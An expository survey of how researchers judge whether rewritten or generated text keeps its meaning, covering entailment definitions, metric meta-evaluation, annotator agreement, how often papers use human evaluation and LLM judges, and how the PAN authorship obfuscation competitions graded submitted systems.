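# Judging whether rewritten or generated text keeps its meaning, and why human evaluation remains the standard

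## What it means for a rewritten text to keep its meaning

Meaning preservation means that readers learn from a rewritten text what they would have learned from the original. It matters wherever a program rewords something that people rely on. In authorship obfuscation, a program rewrites a text so that nobody can recognise the author from the style, which can help both whistleblowers and fraudsters. Researchers in that field want the output to be safe (it hides the author), sound (it keeps the meaning) and sensible (it is well-formed and inconspicuous). A perturbation is a smaller change, to a word or a few letters, that is intended to keep the content the same and is usually made to test or mislead another program. Simplification replaces hard wording with easy wording, and translation puts a text into another language.

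Summarising differs from these because it drops material on purpose. Generation from data starts from a table or a database, so there is no original wording to compare the output with. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites describing a patient's records as a case where users can tolerate very little invented content.

In each of these settings, the output must be checked. In human evaluation, people read the output and rate it. An automatic metric is a program that scores the output, often by comparing it with a human-written reference text. Both methods need a standard for what counts as the same meaning.

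The example from here on is the sentence "The driver must report the accident within ten days." Version A replaces "must" with "may", and this one-word change removes the driver's duty to report. Version B, "Within ten days the driver has to report the accident," keeps the duty even though it changes both the verb and the word order.

### Paraphrase as entailment in both directions

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) gives the standard definitions of entailment and paraphrase. One text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. Both definitions depend on what a human reader would infer, and "most likely" makes them looser than logical proof.

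In a stricter definition, φ₁ and φ₂ are the logical content of the two texts, and B is the background knowledge that all speakers share. The first text entails the second if φ₂ follows from φ₁ and B, and the two are paraphrases if φ₁ also follows from φ₂ and B. For example, "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is Leonardo's work" if B contains the rule that a painting is the work of its painter. The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because a work need not be a painting.

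When entailment holds in only one direction, the rewrite has either lost or added information. Two more rewrites of the example show how to tell these cases apart.

| Rewrite | Does it follow from the original? | Does the original follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | Yes | Yes | Paraphrase |
| "The driver must report the accident." | Yes | No | Omission: the deadline is gone |
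| "The driver must report the accident to the police within ten days." | No | Yes | Invention: the police are new |
| Version A ("may") | Only on a strict reading | No | The duty is gone |

Version A is the hardest row to judge. Anyone who must do something is also permitted to do it, so in strict logic the original entails Version A, and a check that looks only for added information would accept it. However, most readers of a rule take "may" to mean that the driver can choose, which contradicts the original. Version A does not entail the original on either reading of "may".

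Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, applied the two-way test using a program trained to recognise entailment. In one example, the data contained two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated sentence was, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The program first checked whether the sentence entailed each fact. It gave the location a 97% probability of being entailed and the pub 4%, so the pub counted as an omission. It then checked whether the facts together entailed the whole sentence. It gave this a probability of 11% because nothing in the data concerns children, so the sentence counted as containing an invention.

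Entailment is not always needed in both directions. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis cite a human editor who shortened a news sentence about a nun who "will attend the hearing on Friday" to end at "will attend". The short sentence follows from the long one but is not a paraphrase of it, as an editor cutting for length intends. Dušek and Kasner likewise say that when a program also chooses which facts to report, one can check only for invented facts, or run the two-way check on just the chosen facts.

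### A kept meaning and an unnoticed change

People who assess rewritten text often confuse keeping the meaning with making a change nobody notices. Version A changes the meaning, though it keeps eight of the nine words in place. It is grammatical, and a driver who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect the change.

Translation researchers have long evaluated adequacy and fluency separately. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) explains that raters judge adequacy by how much of the source's meaning the translation carries over, which requires knowing both languages. They judge fluency (grammar, spelling, word choice and style) from the output alone, so a rater could correctly give Version A full marks for fluency.

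"Unnoticed" can mean that a rewrite looks like ordinary writing, or that readers don't see how it differs from the original. Version B is unnoticed only in the first sense, since anyone who compares it with the original sees the difference at once. This does no harm to an author hiding their identity, whose readers see only the rewrite, but it might well be a failure for an attacker whose readers know the original wording. So a study that reports that readers noticed nothing should also state which texts they saw and whether they were asked about the meaning.

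### Why sameness depends on context and purpose

Whether one text paraphrases another depends on what a reader infers from them, which varies with the reader and the situation. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give the example of a bomb that explodes near a French bank. A reader can infer that it exploded near a building if the bank lends money, but perhaps not if it is the bank of a river. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) studies cases where paraphrase depends almost entirely on the situation. If one speaker says "That book is mine" and the other answers "That book is yours", the second has paraphrased the first, though the sentences conflict when read out of context.

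They also point out that some scholars think two different sentences never mean exactly the same thing. In practice, people therefore settle for approximate equivalence, and they differ over how approximate it may be. In one of their news interviews, a guest says that maybe the money will help, and the host replies that it can't hurt. Of 20 trained annotators, 9 called the reply a paraphrase. It is hard to call either group wrong, because the reply can express mild agreement or mean that the money won't help but won't do any harm either.

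The reader's purpose matters as much as the situation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used two-way entailment to group a model's answers by meaning. When asked when a television service had launched, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The test put these answers in separate groups, which was correct by its definition because the year does not entail the day. The researchers judged that the difference was probably irrelevant to that question. In the accident example, losing a date might be harmless in a newspaper summary but ruinous for a driver on the ninth day. Long passages are harder to judge because they contain many claims, and two passages can agree on only some of them. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into single claims before testing them.

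Words that mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, such as "automobile" and "vehicle", can differ in law. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, note that under Quebec law an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force, so bicycles count as vehicles. A simplified insurance clause that swaps one word for the other would keep its meaning for most readers but could be interpreted differently in court.

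### How researchers test an evaluation method

Evaluation methods also need testing, which is called meta-evaluation. Researchers typically have people rate a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs, and measure how closely the two sets of scores move together, usually with a correlation. A correlation of 1 means the scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they form a falling straight line. Correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a metric that rates every text two points too high can still reach 1.

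*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a metric. Segment-level meta-evaluation concerns its scores for individual translations, while system-level meta-evaluation concerns how well it ranks whole translation programs. The formulas in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) show the difference. In them, m systems each produce an output for each of n inputs. Table X holds the human scores and table Y holds the metric's scores, with a row for each input and a column for each system, and C is the correlation.

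- For single texts, correlate within each row and then average over the rows: r = (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
- For systems, average each column first and then correlate the averages: r = C(X̄, Ȳ).

In the second formula, errors on individual texts can cancel out when the scores are averaged. For example, if a metric overrates every Version A and underrates every Version B by the same amount, and each system produces equal numbers of each, the system averages will be correct even though every individual score is wrong.

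Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of scoring programs with human ratings in the yearly evaluation campaign of the machine translation conference WMT. On the language pairs that had reference translations, the language model GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, tied for first at ranking systems but came eighteenth at scoring single segments. A simple metric from 2015 that counts overlapping strings of letters came fourth at ranking systems and second at scoring segments. The organisers, who had picked unusually long and difficult source texts that year, were surprised by how well the simple metrics did and could not fully explain it. Still, the results show why a metric's success at ranking systems should not be taken as evidence that it judges any one text well. Figures from different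 papers are also hard to compare, because developers have validated their metrics on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation measures and with human ratings of uneven quality, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*.

All of this assumes the human ratings are reliable, so researchers also measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same rating. The raw percentage is misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of rewrites as "meaning kept". If they chose those 90% at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe, corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by the largest possible improvement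 over chance. If the two raters agree on 85% of the items, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 9 and 10 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 10. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

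Ratings of meaning tend to have low alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. In two samples of 100 interview exchanges, Wegmann and colleagues found that an annotator matched the majority of the others about equally often (71% and 72%), but alpha was 0.32 in the first sample and 0.23 in the second. The second sample held few paraphrases, so annotators were more likely to agree by chance. Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students rate, from 1 to 10, how well 297 simplified insurance passages kept their legal meaning, and alpha was 0.10.

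### Why a good correlation is not a guarantee

Someone who releases every rewrite that scores above a threshold on a metric wants a guarantee that no text with a changed meaning ever passes. A single Version A above the threshold refutes that guarantee, but a correlation only summarises a sample and can stay high despite such an error. If a checker judges 1,000 rewrites, 500 of which keep the meaning, and its only mistake is to pass one Version A, its correlation with the human verdicts is 0.998, even though the driver who receives that text may still miss the deadline.

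A checker can easily guarantee that it will hardly ever pass a changed meaning by rejecting everything except exact copies, but it is then useless because it also rejects Version B. The user needs a checker that never accepts texts like Version A and usually accepts texts like Version B. A guarantee also requires agreement on which texts have changed their meaning, which exists for Version A but not for "it can't hurt".

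The legal study shows how much the two standards can differ. BERTScore, a metric that compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, correlated at 0.46 with the law students' ratings. When Beauchemin and colleagues added trivially easy pairs, some of identical sentences and some of unrelated ones, the correlation rose to 0.94, even though the metric had not improved. Its typical error on the ten-point scale grew from 3.6 points to 5.1. On the original pairs, it scored 82% of the simplifications higher than the students had. Overrating is more dangerous than underrating, which only leads to good rewrites being discarded. BERTScore was using a language model built for English on French text, so it would probably do better on English text, but the language does not explain the jump from 0.46 to 0.94.

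The same team trained its own metric, which correlated with the human ratings at 0.74 and never exceeded them. This is surprising because the model was trained to match the ratings, not to stay below them. Even if the result is correct, it doesn't guarantee that the metric will never exceed a human rating. The team drew its test pairs from the same 297 passages, and even 297 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in a hundred.

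Correlation with human scores may still be all that one needs for comparing systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) have people rate a small sample of outputs, run a metric on a much larger one, and use the human sample to correct the metric's bias. If the larger sample is large enough, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. Since the correlation is squared, even a metric that is negatively correlated with human scores can save work. The method gives an unbiased estimate of how much better one system is than another on average, but it can't be used to certify an individual text.

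The yearly evaluation campaigns have begun to include a task closer to an accept-or-reject decision. WMT (2026) lists the detection of error-free segments separately from the prediction of quality scores. When a system answers yes or no for each segment, the organisers can count how many faulty segments it accepts.

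## How often researchers use human evaluation

Three separate counts found human evaluation in fewer than half of the 2025 papers on generated text. Researchers still used it that year in meta-evaluation, to decide whether other evaluation methods worked. Reiter (2026) is therefore right to complain, in *Future of NLG evaluation*, that benchmarks and metrics dominate the field, but other researchers who study evaluation also have good reason to call human judgement the gold standard.

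### Two large counts

For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which cover language processing in general, and INLG, which specialises in natural language generation (NLG). They used three large language models to classify each paper on four yes-or-no questions: whether it was about generating text, and whether it evaluated the output with automatic metrics, with people, or with an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate texts in place of a person). They took the majority answer and used a fourth model to check it against the paper. They excluded tasks such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, where correctness matters more than the quality of the text, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers.

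To check the models, eleven researchers read 110 of the papers themselves. According to an earlier version of the study, *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), the models' final answers matched the researchers' on human evaluation for 90% of papers and on LLM judges for 95%. The models did worse at deciding whether a paper was about generation (77%), but the researchers agreed with each other on that question for only 82% of papers.

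About 95% of the 3,334 papers used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking the share using human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, covered a much longer period with a simpler method. They searched 24,291 papers, dating from 1952 to 2025, for phrases that indicate an evaluation method, such as "manual evaluation", "crowdsourcing" or the name of a metric. By this count, between 34% and 42% of papers have used human evaluation each year since 2018, and a regression over 2015 to 2025 showed no significant trend. Of all the papers, 57.8% used only automatic metrics.

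Papers that rely on human evaluation alone made up 10–22% of the total in the periods before 2000, but only 2–3% in 2020–2025. Over the same time, papers that combine human ratings with metrics rose from under 10% to over 30%. Researchers who recruit raters now nearly always report metric scores as well.

Schmidtová and colleagues found 19 papers from 2023 that used an LLM judge, 109 from 2024 and 224 from 2025. Of these papers, 38.6% reported no human evaluation.

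### High rates at INLG, low rates in translation

In the keyword count, 53.1% of INLG papers included human evaluation, compared with 36.0% at the general conferences. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between INLG and the other conferences once they controlled for task, so the gap may reflect the tasks people work on in INLG papers rather than higher standards among specialists in generation.

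The use of human evaluation varies by task. In the keyword count, about 53% of papers on question generation used it, and most other tasks fell between 37% and 47%. Machine translation was far lower, at about 28%. Schmidtová and colleagues attribute this to its unusually mature metrics, which developers calibrate against human ratings from the WMT campaigns. Most other generation tasks have nothing comparable. A translation researcher who reports only a well-calibrated metric is therefore still relying indirectly on human judgement.

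In the 2010s, though, most translation researchers did not use the best-calibrated metrics. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, a metric from 2002 that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. In 74.3% of the papers, researchers used no other metric and no human ratings, and this share reached 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences, apart from the papers that proposed them.

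One reason may be that accuracy had little influence on which metrics researchers chose. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that the usual metrics didn't mean much but kept using them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants. Yang and colleagues found that the share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when 39.0% used COMET, a newer metric trained on human ratings.

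### How often people rate meaning

Human evaluation doesn't always cover whether the text kept its meaning. Yang and colleagues sorted human raters' criteria into standard categories. Fluency was the most common, appearing in 806 papers. Consistency with the input, which includes faithfulness and meaning preservation, appeared in 476, and the absence of omissions in 408. Only 28 papers used the words "meaning preservation".

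Asking people whether the meaning was kept is more standard in research on rewriting. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (2021) covers 97 papers on programs that change one attribute of a sentence, such as its formality, while keeping the rest. It treats meaning preservation as one of three main things for people to rate, along with fluency and whether the style changed as intended.

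Interest in the question has also grown elsewhere, because language models often invent facts. Schmidtová and colleagues found that among papers with human evaluation, the share mentioning faithfulness rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. They counted any mention of the word, so not all of these papers had people rate faithfulness.

### Why the counts disagree

The two counts differ on whether human evaluation is declining, and one's figure for LLM judges is more than three times the other's. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) address both points with a third count in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They used keywords and then three language models to select 3,620 papers on long-form generation, which they define to exclude translation and code. They found human evaluation in 61% of these papers in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

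| | Yang and colleagues | Schmidtová and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,334 | 24,291 | 3,620 |
| Years | 2020–2025 | 1952–2025 | 2023–2025 |
| Method | Language models read the full text | Keyword search | Keywords, then language models |
| Share on translation | About a quarter | Over half | None |
| Human evaluation | Fell from 51% to 43% | 34–42% each year since 2018 | 61%, 66%, then 43% |
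| LLM judges in 2025 | 46% | Roughly 12–14% | No yearly figure |

Much of the disagreement about whether human evaluation is declining probably comes from translation, where it was already rare and has not become rarer. Suppose half the papers in a collection are about translation, and the share of these that use human evaluation stays at 30%, while the share among the other papers falls from 51% to 43%. The overall share then falls only from 40.5% to 36.5%, and both figures are within the range that Schmidtová and colleagues report. A trend line fitted over eleven years could easily miss a fall this small if it came at the end.

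Their choice of venues may also hide a decline. For the years up to 2022 they drew on an archive of 215 venues, including workshops, but for later years they covered only nine major ones. They point out that workshop papers use human evaluation less often, so leaving workshops out raises the later figures. Yang and colleagues used the same four conferences for every year.

So the decline is probably real outside translation, but it is recent and only in share. In Mei and colleagues' data, the number of long-form papers with human evaluation rose from 573 in 2024 to 872 in 2025. Their share fell because the total number of long-form papers more than doubled, from 871 to 2,018. As a share of all papers at those conferences, human evaluation rose slightly, from 20% to 22%. Misclassification may also account for some of the measured drop. The team read 356 of the papers that had passed their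 filters and found that 72 did not belong. If the filters let in more doubtful papers in 2025 than before, the drop would look larger than it was.

The gap in the use of LLM judges has a different cause. Schmidtová and colleagues give no percentage for 2025, but they found over 650 papers with human evaluation that year. If those were 34% to 42% of all papers, the total was roughly 1,550 to 1,900, and their 224 papers with an LLM judge were about 12% to 14% of it. Translation papers seldom use LLM judges, but even if they made up half of the collection and never used one, Yang and colleagues' 46% would fall only to 23%, which is still higher.

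The rest of the gap is probably due to papers that the keyword search missed. Schmidtová and colleagues favoured precision (most of what the search finds is correct) over recall (the search finds most of what is there), and they describe their counts of methods as a conservative lower bound. To detect an LLM judge, they looked for a model's name followed by a verb of judging, as in "GPT-4 evaluates", which would miss a sentence such as "we scored the outputs with GPT-4". They measured a recall of 82.4% on 51 papers that people had annotated. That is too high to explain the gap, so recall for LLM judges in particular must have been much lower.

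Mei and colleagues' evidence also favours the higher figure. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full, all of which used human evaluation, and found LLM judges in half of them. The sample isn't random, but a rate of 12% to 14% across the field would be hard to reconcile with that result.

Whether most papers used human evaluation before 2025 depends on which tasks are counted. Over all six years, just over half of Yang and colleagues' papers used it (1,711 of 3,334), compared with 37% of papers in the keyword count (8,894 of 24,291). In 2025, the share was below half in all three counts. The counts also give every human study equal weight, however small. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the median study had three annotators and 170 texts, so a paper can count as using human evaluation even when most of its conclusions rest on metrics.

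### Human evaluation as the check on other methods

Researchers use human evaluation less often than its authority would suggest, mostly because of its cost. Developers change a system many times before they publish it, and Schmidtová and colleagues point out that running a human study after every change would be impractical. They therefore call automatic metrics a structural necessity, but still regard human evaluation based on real tasks as the final arbiter of quality. The researchers who counted how often papers use human evaluation also combined the two methods. They used programs to process thousands of papers and had people read a sample to check the results.

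If human evaluation is the standard, we would expect researchers who use an LLM judge to compare it with human ratings. Yang and colleagues found 254 papers that explicitly did so. Whether that is a small share depends on which papers are counted in the total.

| Papers counted | Number | Share that compared the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers analysed | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers with an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
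| Papers with an LLM judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The study's headline figure, "fewer than 8%", is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no LLM judge to check. Among the papers that used one, 37.4% compared it with people, which is the more relevant figure. The study also gives a figure of 16% for 2025, which is best read as a share of all that year's papers. Since 46% of them used an LLM judge, about 35% of the papers with a judge compared it with people. On that reading, checking has spread no faster than the use of LLM judges.

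These numbers are approximate, because pairs of researchers who read a sample of the papers agreed only 76% of the time on whether a paper contained such a comparison. A comparison can also show that a judge's ratings match people's poorly. On average, the judges' ratings matched people's better on overall quality than on fluency.

The two large counts agree closely on how often researchers use an LLM judge without any human evaluation. In Yang and colleagues' data, 246 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge (36%) had no human evaluation, close to the 38.6% in the keyword count. Schmidtová and colleagues give a higher figure for how often the judge was checked. In their data, 86.2% of the papers with both methods mention validating or manually checking the model's output, or 53% of all papers with an LLM judge. But a mention of manual checking is weaker evidence than an explicit comparison of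 results, so the lower figure of 37% is the better guide to how many judges researchers had actually tested.

A team may have a good reason to skip the comparison, such as an earlier study that validated the same judge on the same task, but the study it relies on may have tested something else. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers by hand and finds that 23 of them (70%) compared the judge with human ratings or other trusted labels. That is a much higher rate than Yang and colleagues found, but a paper needed to check only one language to count. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on how many languages the model covers instead of checking it against Nepali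 speakers.

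## Why authorship obfuscation could not be scored automatically

Authorship obfuscation has no metrics comparable to those in translation, which developers have calibrated against years of human ratings. When PAN, a series of public competitions in text forensics, took up the task in 2016, the organisers used programs to test whether a rewrite hid its author, but had a person read the texts to judge whether they kept their meaning and made sense. They used the same approach in 2018 to compare seven obfuscation programs.

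### Safe, sound and sensible

Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2016), in *Author Obfuscation*, set out three criteria: a rewritten text should be safe (it hides the author), sound (it keeps the meaning) and sensible (it doesn't look altered). Any one of these is easy to meet alone. Kocher and Savoy (2018), in *UniNE at CLEF 2018*, point out that a program that changes nothing is sound and sensible but not safe. A program that replaced every text with an unrelated, well-written one would be safe and sensible but not sound. Broken English may hide the author and still let a patient reader work out the meaning, but any reader can see that the text has been altered. A high score on one criterion therefore means little until someone has checked the other two on the same texts.

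The definition of soundness changed over time. PAN's 2016 task description required the rewrite to be "textually entailed" with the original, which leaves the direction of entailment open. If the rewrite only has to follow from the original, a program can delete details and its output will still count as sound. "The driver must report the accident" would pass, even though it omits the deadline given in the original.

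*Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018* (Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, 2018) instead called a text sound if it paraphrases the original, which rules out omissions as well as inventions. The new wording probably made little difference to the grading, because the organisers assessed soundness the same way as before and PAN's call for evaluation methods still referred to entailment.

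Neither definition fits what the organisers were willing to accept. Their task description gives the example of rewriting "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as "Lazy lay the dog when an auburn fox quickly jumped over him." A brown fox need not be auburn, and a lazy dog need not be lying down, so the rewrite does not strictly follow from the original, though few readers would mind. A person can judge that a rewrite is close enough without defining the standard, but a metric needs a threshold that someone has to justify.

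### Why the organisers read the texts themselves

In 2016, Potthast and colleagues argued that the available tools were not good enough for automatic scoring. Researchers had not agreed on a metric for paraphrase, and the existing metrics compared single sentences. The competition texts were much longer. According to Kocher and Savoy, the 205 training texts ranged from under 500 words to almost 4,000.

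Applying a sentence metric to a document requires pairing each sentence with its counterpart, which is hard when a program has split, merged or moved sentences. The competition made this a little easier by requiring each program to list every piece of the original, at most about 50 words long, next to its replacement. But comparing the pieces one pair at a time can't detect damage caused by their order. Kocher and Savoy's program left nearly every sentence unchanged, but it often moved the whole second paragraph to just after the first sentence, for reasons they could not explain. The assessor found the result odd to read, but a sentence metric would have detected almost no problems with it.

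Readability was no easier to automate, because the programs for judging whether sentences were grammatical were too weak. Two years later, in the organisers' 2018 overview, Potthast and colleagues still described the technology for recognising paraphrase, entailment and grammaticality as "not mature enough to easily replace manual inspection".

These objections all concern the tools of the time, and better tools could in principle overcome every one.

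### Forty-four programs and one reader

The organisers put far more machinery into measuring safety. An authorship verifier is a program that decides whether the same person wrote two texts. PAN originally planned to use four of them, but Potthast and colleagues ended up running 44, which other teams had built for earlier competitions. For each verifier they measured impact, the share of its correct "same author" verdicts that the obfuscator overturned:

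impact = 1 − (recall after obfuscation / recall before)

Recall here is the share of same-author cases that the verifier recognises. If it recognised 80 of 100 such cases before obfuscation and 60 afterwards, the impact is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25.

By 2018 the organisers had found this measure unfair, because an obfuscator could get an impact of 0.5 by overturning one of a bad verifier's only two correct verdicts. They replaced it with a points system that gives an obfuscator more points for fooling an accurate verifier, and more for succeeding on a text whose author most verifiers identify correctly. A verifier that does no better than guessing gets no weight, and verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes share their weight. The organisers also simulated attempts to rig the ranking by adding 40 mock verifiers.

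The organisers relied on a single human assessor each year to judge meaning and readability. According to their 2018 overview, the assessor read three texts from each system without knowing which program had produced them, marked errors, and graded sensibleness from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail). The assessor then read the originals and graded soundness as correct, passable or incorrect. This order makes sense because someone who has just read the original may understand a garbled rewrite that other readers would not.

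The table combines the impact figures from the 2018 overview with the grades from all three years. The programs go by their teams' names.

| Program | Year | Impact | Sensibleness (1 is best) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | 2017 | 0.45 | 2–3 | Incorrect |
| Mihaylova | 2016 | 0.39 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Keswani | 2016 | 0.37 | 5 | Incorrect |
| Rahgouy | 2018 | 0.35 | 3 | Passable on average |
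| Bakhteev and Khazov | 2017 | 0.25 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Kocher and Savoy | 2018 | 0.22 | 1–2 | Passable |
| Mansoorizadeh | 2016 | 0.15 | 2 | Correct to passable |

Programs that hid the author better generally did more damage to the text. The two gentlest programs were graded best for readability, and the three with the highest impact all failed on soundness. Potthast and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet built a program that was both safe and faithful. Even the safest scored only about 43% of the points possible for a perfect obfuscator. Bakhteev and Khazov's program did poorly on everything, which shows that damaging a text does not guarantee hiding its author.

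Castro's program had the highest impact and a respectable grade for readability, yet the assessor judged its texts incorrect. Checking only whether the output hid the author and read well would have missed this. The figures for the leading programs are somewhat uncertain, since Kocher and Savoy's table lists Mihaylova's program as having the highest impact, at 0.45. But the assessor also judged Mihaylova's texts incorrect, so whichever table is right, the program with the highest impact did not keep the meaning.

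In 2016, Potthast and colleagues found, among other errors, that Mansoorizadeh's program had changed "machine" to "car". A grammar check would accept the change because both words are nouns. Despite this error, the program, which changed at most one word per sentence, received grades of correct and passable. A document graded as a whole can still score well with a wrong word that would matter a great deal in a contract.

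Three texts per system is also a very small sample, although the assessor spot-checked others. If a program ruins one text in four, three texts picked at random will all be fine 42% of the time (0.75³), while ten will all be fine only about 6% of the time. A small sample can expose a program that garbles nearly everything, but it can't establish that a good program is reliable. With only one assessor, there was also no way to measure agreement between assessors.

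### The call for automatic measures

The organisers did not want to rely on human readers indefinitely, so from 2016 they invited other researchers to submit automatic measures. Liebeck, Modaresi and Conrad (2016) submitted one for soundness in *Evaluating Safety, Soundness and Sensibleness of Obfuscation Systems*. They matched each word of the original with the most similar word of the rewrite, and vice versa, then averaged the similarities and scaled the result so that 5 meant complete equivalence. Unlike a human assessor, their program could score every rewrite in the competition.

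It gave Mansoorizadeh's program an average of 4.87, Mihaylova's 4.48 and Keswani's 4.04. These marks are high, although the assessor judged the texts from two of the programs incorrect. One passage from Keswani's program, which includes stray German words, begins "it is difficult to across, Once the Mitbürgers unschön is faint".

The score ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get a perfect 5 when compared. In the sentence about the driver, Version A changes "must" to "may" but keeps the other eight of the nine words. If the unmatched word counts for nothing, Version A scores 5 × 8/9, or about 4.4. Version B keeps the driver's duty but has two new words, "has" and "to", so it scores only about 4.2 on the same assumption. The real program would give some credit for similar words, so the exact figures would differ. But a rewrite still scores higher for keeping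 more of the original words, even if the words it changes alter the meaning.

Liebeck and colleagues ranked the systems plausibly, with the assessor's top-graded program first. But nobody could tell from a score of 4.48 out of 5 that the texts had failed.

No automatic score was attempted for sensibleness, because badly written text can still be understandable, and a grammar score would miss this. An example is a clumsy question from a foreign speaker in an online forum. Instead, three annotators read 60 rewrites from each system and rated them from 0 (incomprehensible) to 2 (comprehensible). They agreed well on which texts were incomprehensible, but less well on whether a text was fully or only partly comprehensible.

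The organisers repeated the call as a separate task, PAN's *Obfuscation Evaluation 2018* (2018), and asked for programs that would output a number for any of the three criteria. But the paragraph on how these programs would be judged is about detecting plagiarism in a submitted corpus, and appears to be left over from a different task. A team building a soundness metric could not have learned from it what counted as a good one. The overview of that year's competition describes two new obfuscators but no new measure of meaning or readability, and the organisers went back to grading by hand.

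The organisers could have tested a metric against their own grades, but a few dozen verdicts on a three-point scale would have been weak evidence of whether it worked. They hoped metrics would let them stop collecting human judgements, but calibrating a metric requires collecting those judgements first.

### What the survey of the field found

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) reviewed the research on authorship obfuscation and concluded that automatic methods did not reliably keep the meaning of a text. Many researchers had assumed that translating a text back and forth, or swapping in synonyms, would preserve its meaning. In the translation studies, nobody had properly measured grammar, meaning and concealment together.

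Only one of the automatic methods reviewed, A⁴NT, included a measure of meaning in the program itself. A⁴NT is a neural network that learns to fool a classifier while staying close to the original sentence. On METEOR, a translation metric that rewards overlapping words and known paraphrases, it scored 0.69 when disguising a blogger's gender, 0.79 for age, and 0.29 when rewriting Barack Obama's speeches in Donald Trump's style and vice versa. In the speeches, it changed "because i do care" to "because they don't care", and "their situation is getting worse" to "their media is getting worse".

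METEOR did give by far its lowest score, 0.29, to the task that produced the reversed sentences. But nobody can tell from that score what went wrong, or conclude from a score of 0.79 that nothing did. The developers argued that their scores exceeded those of automatic paraphrasing programs. Gröndahl and Asokan replied that those programs had worked on different texts, so the comparison shows little.

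They also criticized the way researchers used human readers. A study may show that people prefer one program's output to another's, but people forced to choose between two bad rewrites will still choose one. An author who wants to publish a text needs to know whether either rewrite is acceptable. Without established baselines, average ratings also don't show this. In one study, crowd workers gave texts that had been translated through nine languages an average readability of 2.8 out of 5, which is hard to interpret on its own.

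In the same study, readers gave texts that crowd workers had rewritten by hand an average readability of 4.29 out of 5. Gröndahl and Asokan mistakenly take this score as evidence in their survey that the workers had largely kept the meaning. A text can be readable without keeping the original meaning, and Castro's program also produced readable texts.

Outputs don't each need checking if a system makes only edits that cannot change the meaning. Gröndahl and Asokan regarded simple rules as the only automatic approach that had so far made this possible, though such rules concealed authorship weakly. The people who write the rules can still misjudge which edits are harmless. Kocher and Savoy treated "However" and "On the contrary" as equal in meaning. But after "The car was old", the sentence "However, it ran well" adds a point in the car's favour, while "On the contrary, it ran well" appears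 to deny that it was old. Another of their rules, which they acknowledged could go wrong, would turn "the beginning of the 20th century" into "the 20th beginning century".

Human readers are not the best judges of one part of sensibleness, which is whether a rewrite is inconspicuous. The survey describes a study in which a program identified which of two translation services had processed a text, with an average success rate of 91%. Software like this can detect signs of rewriting that a reader misses, so a human judgment of "inconspicuous" may falsely reassure a whistleblower whose opponent has it.

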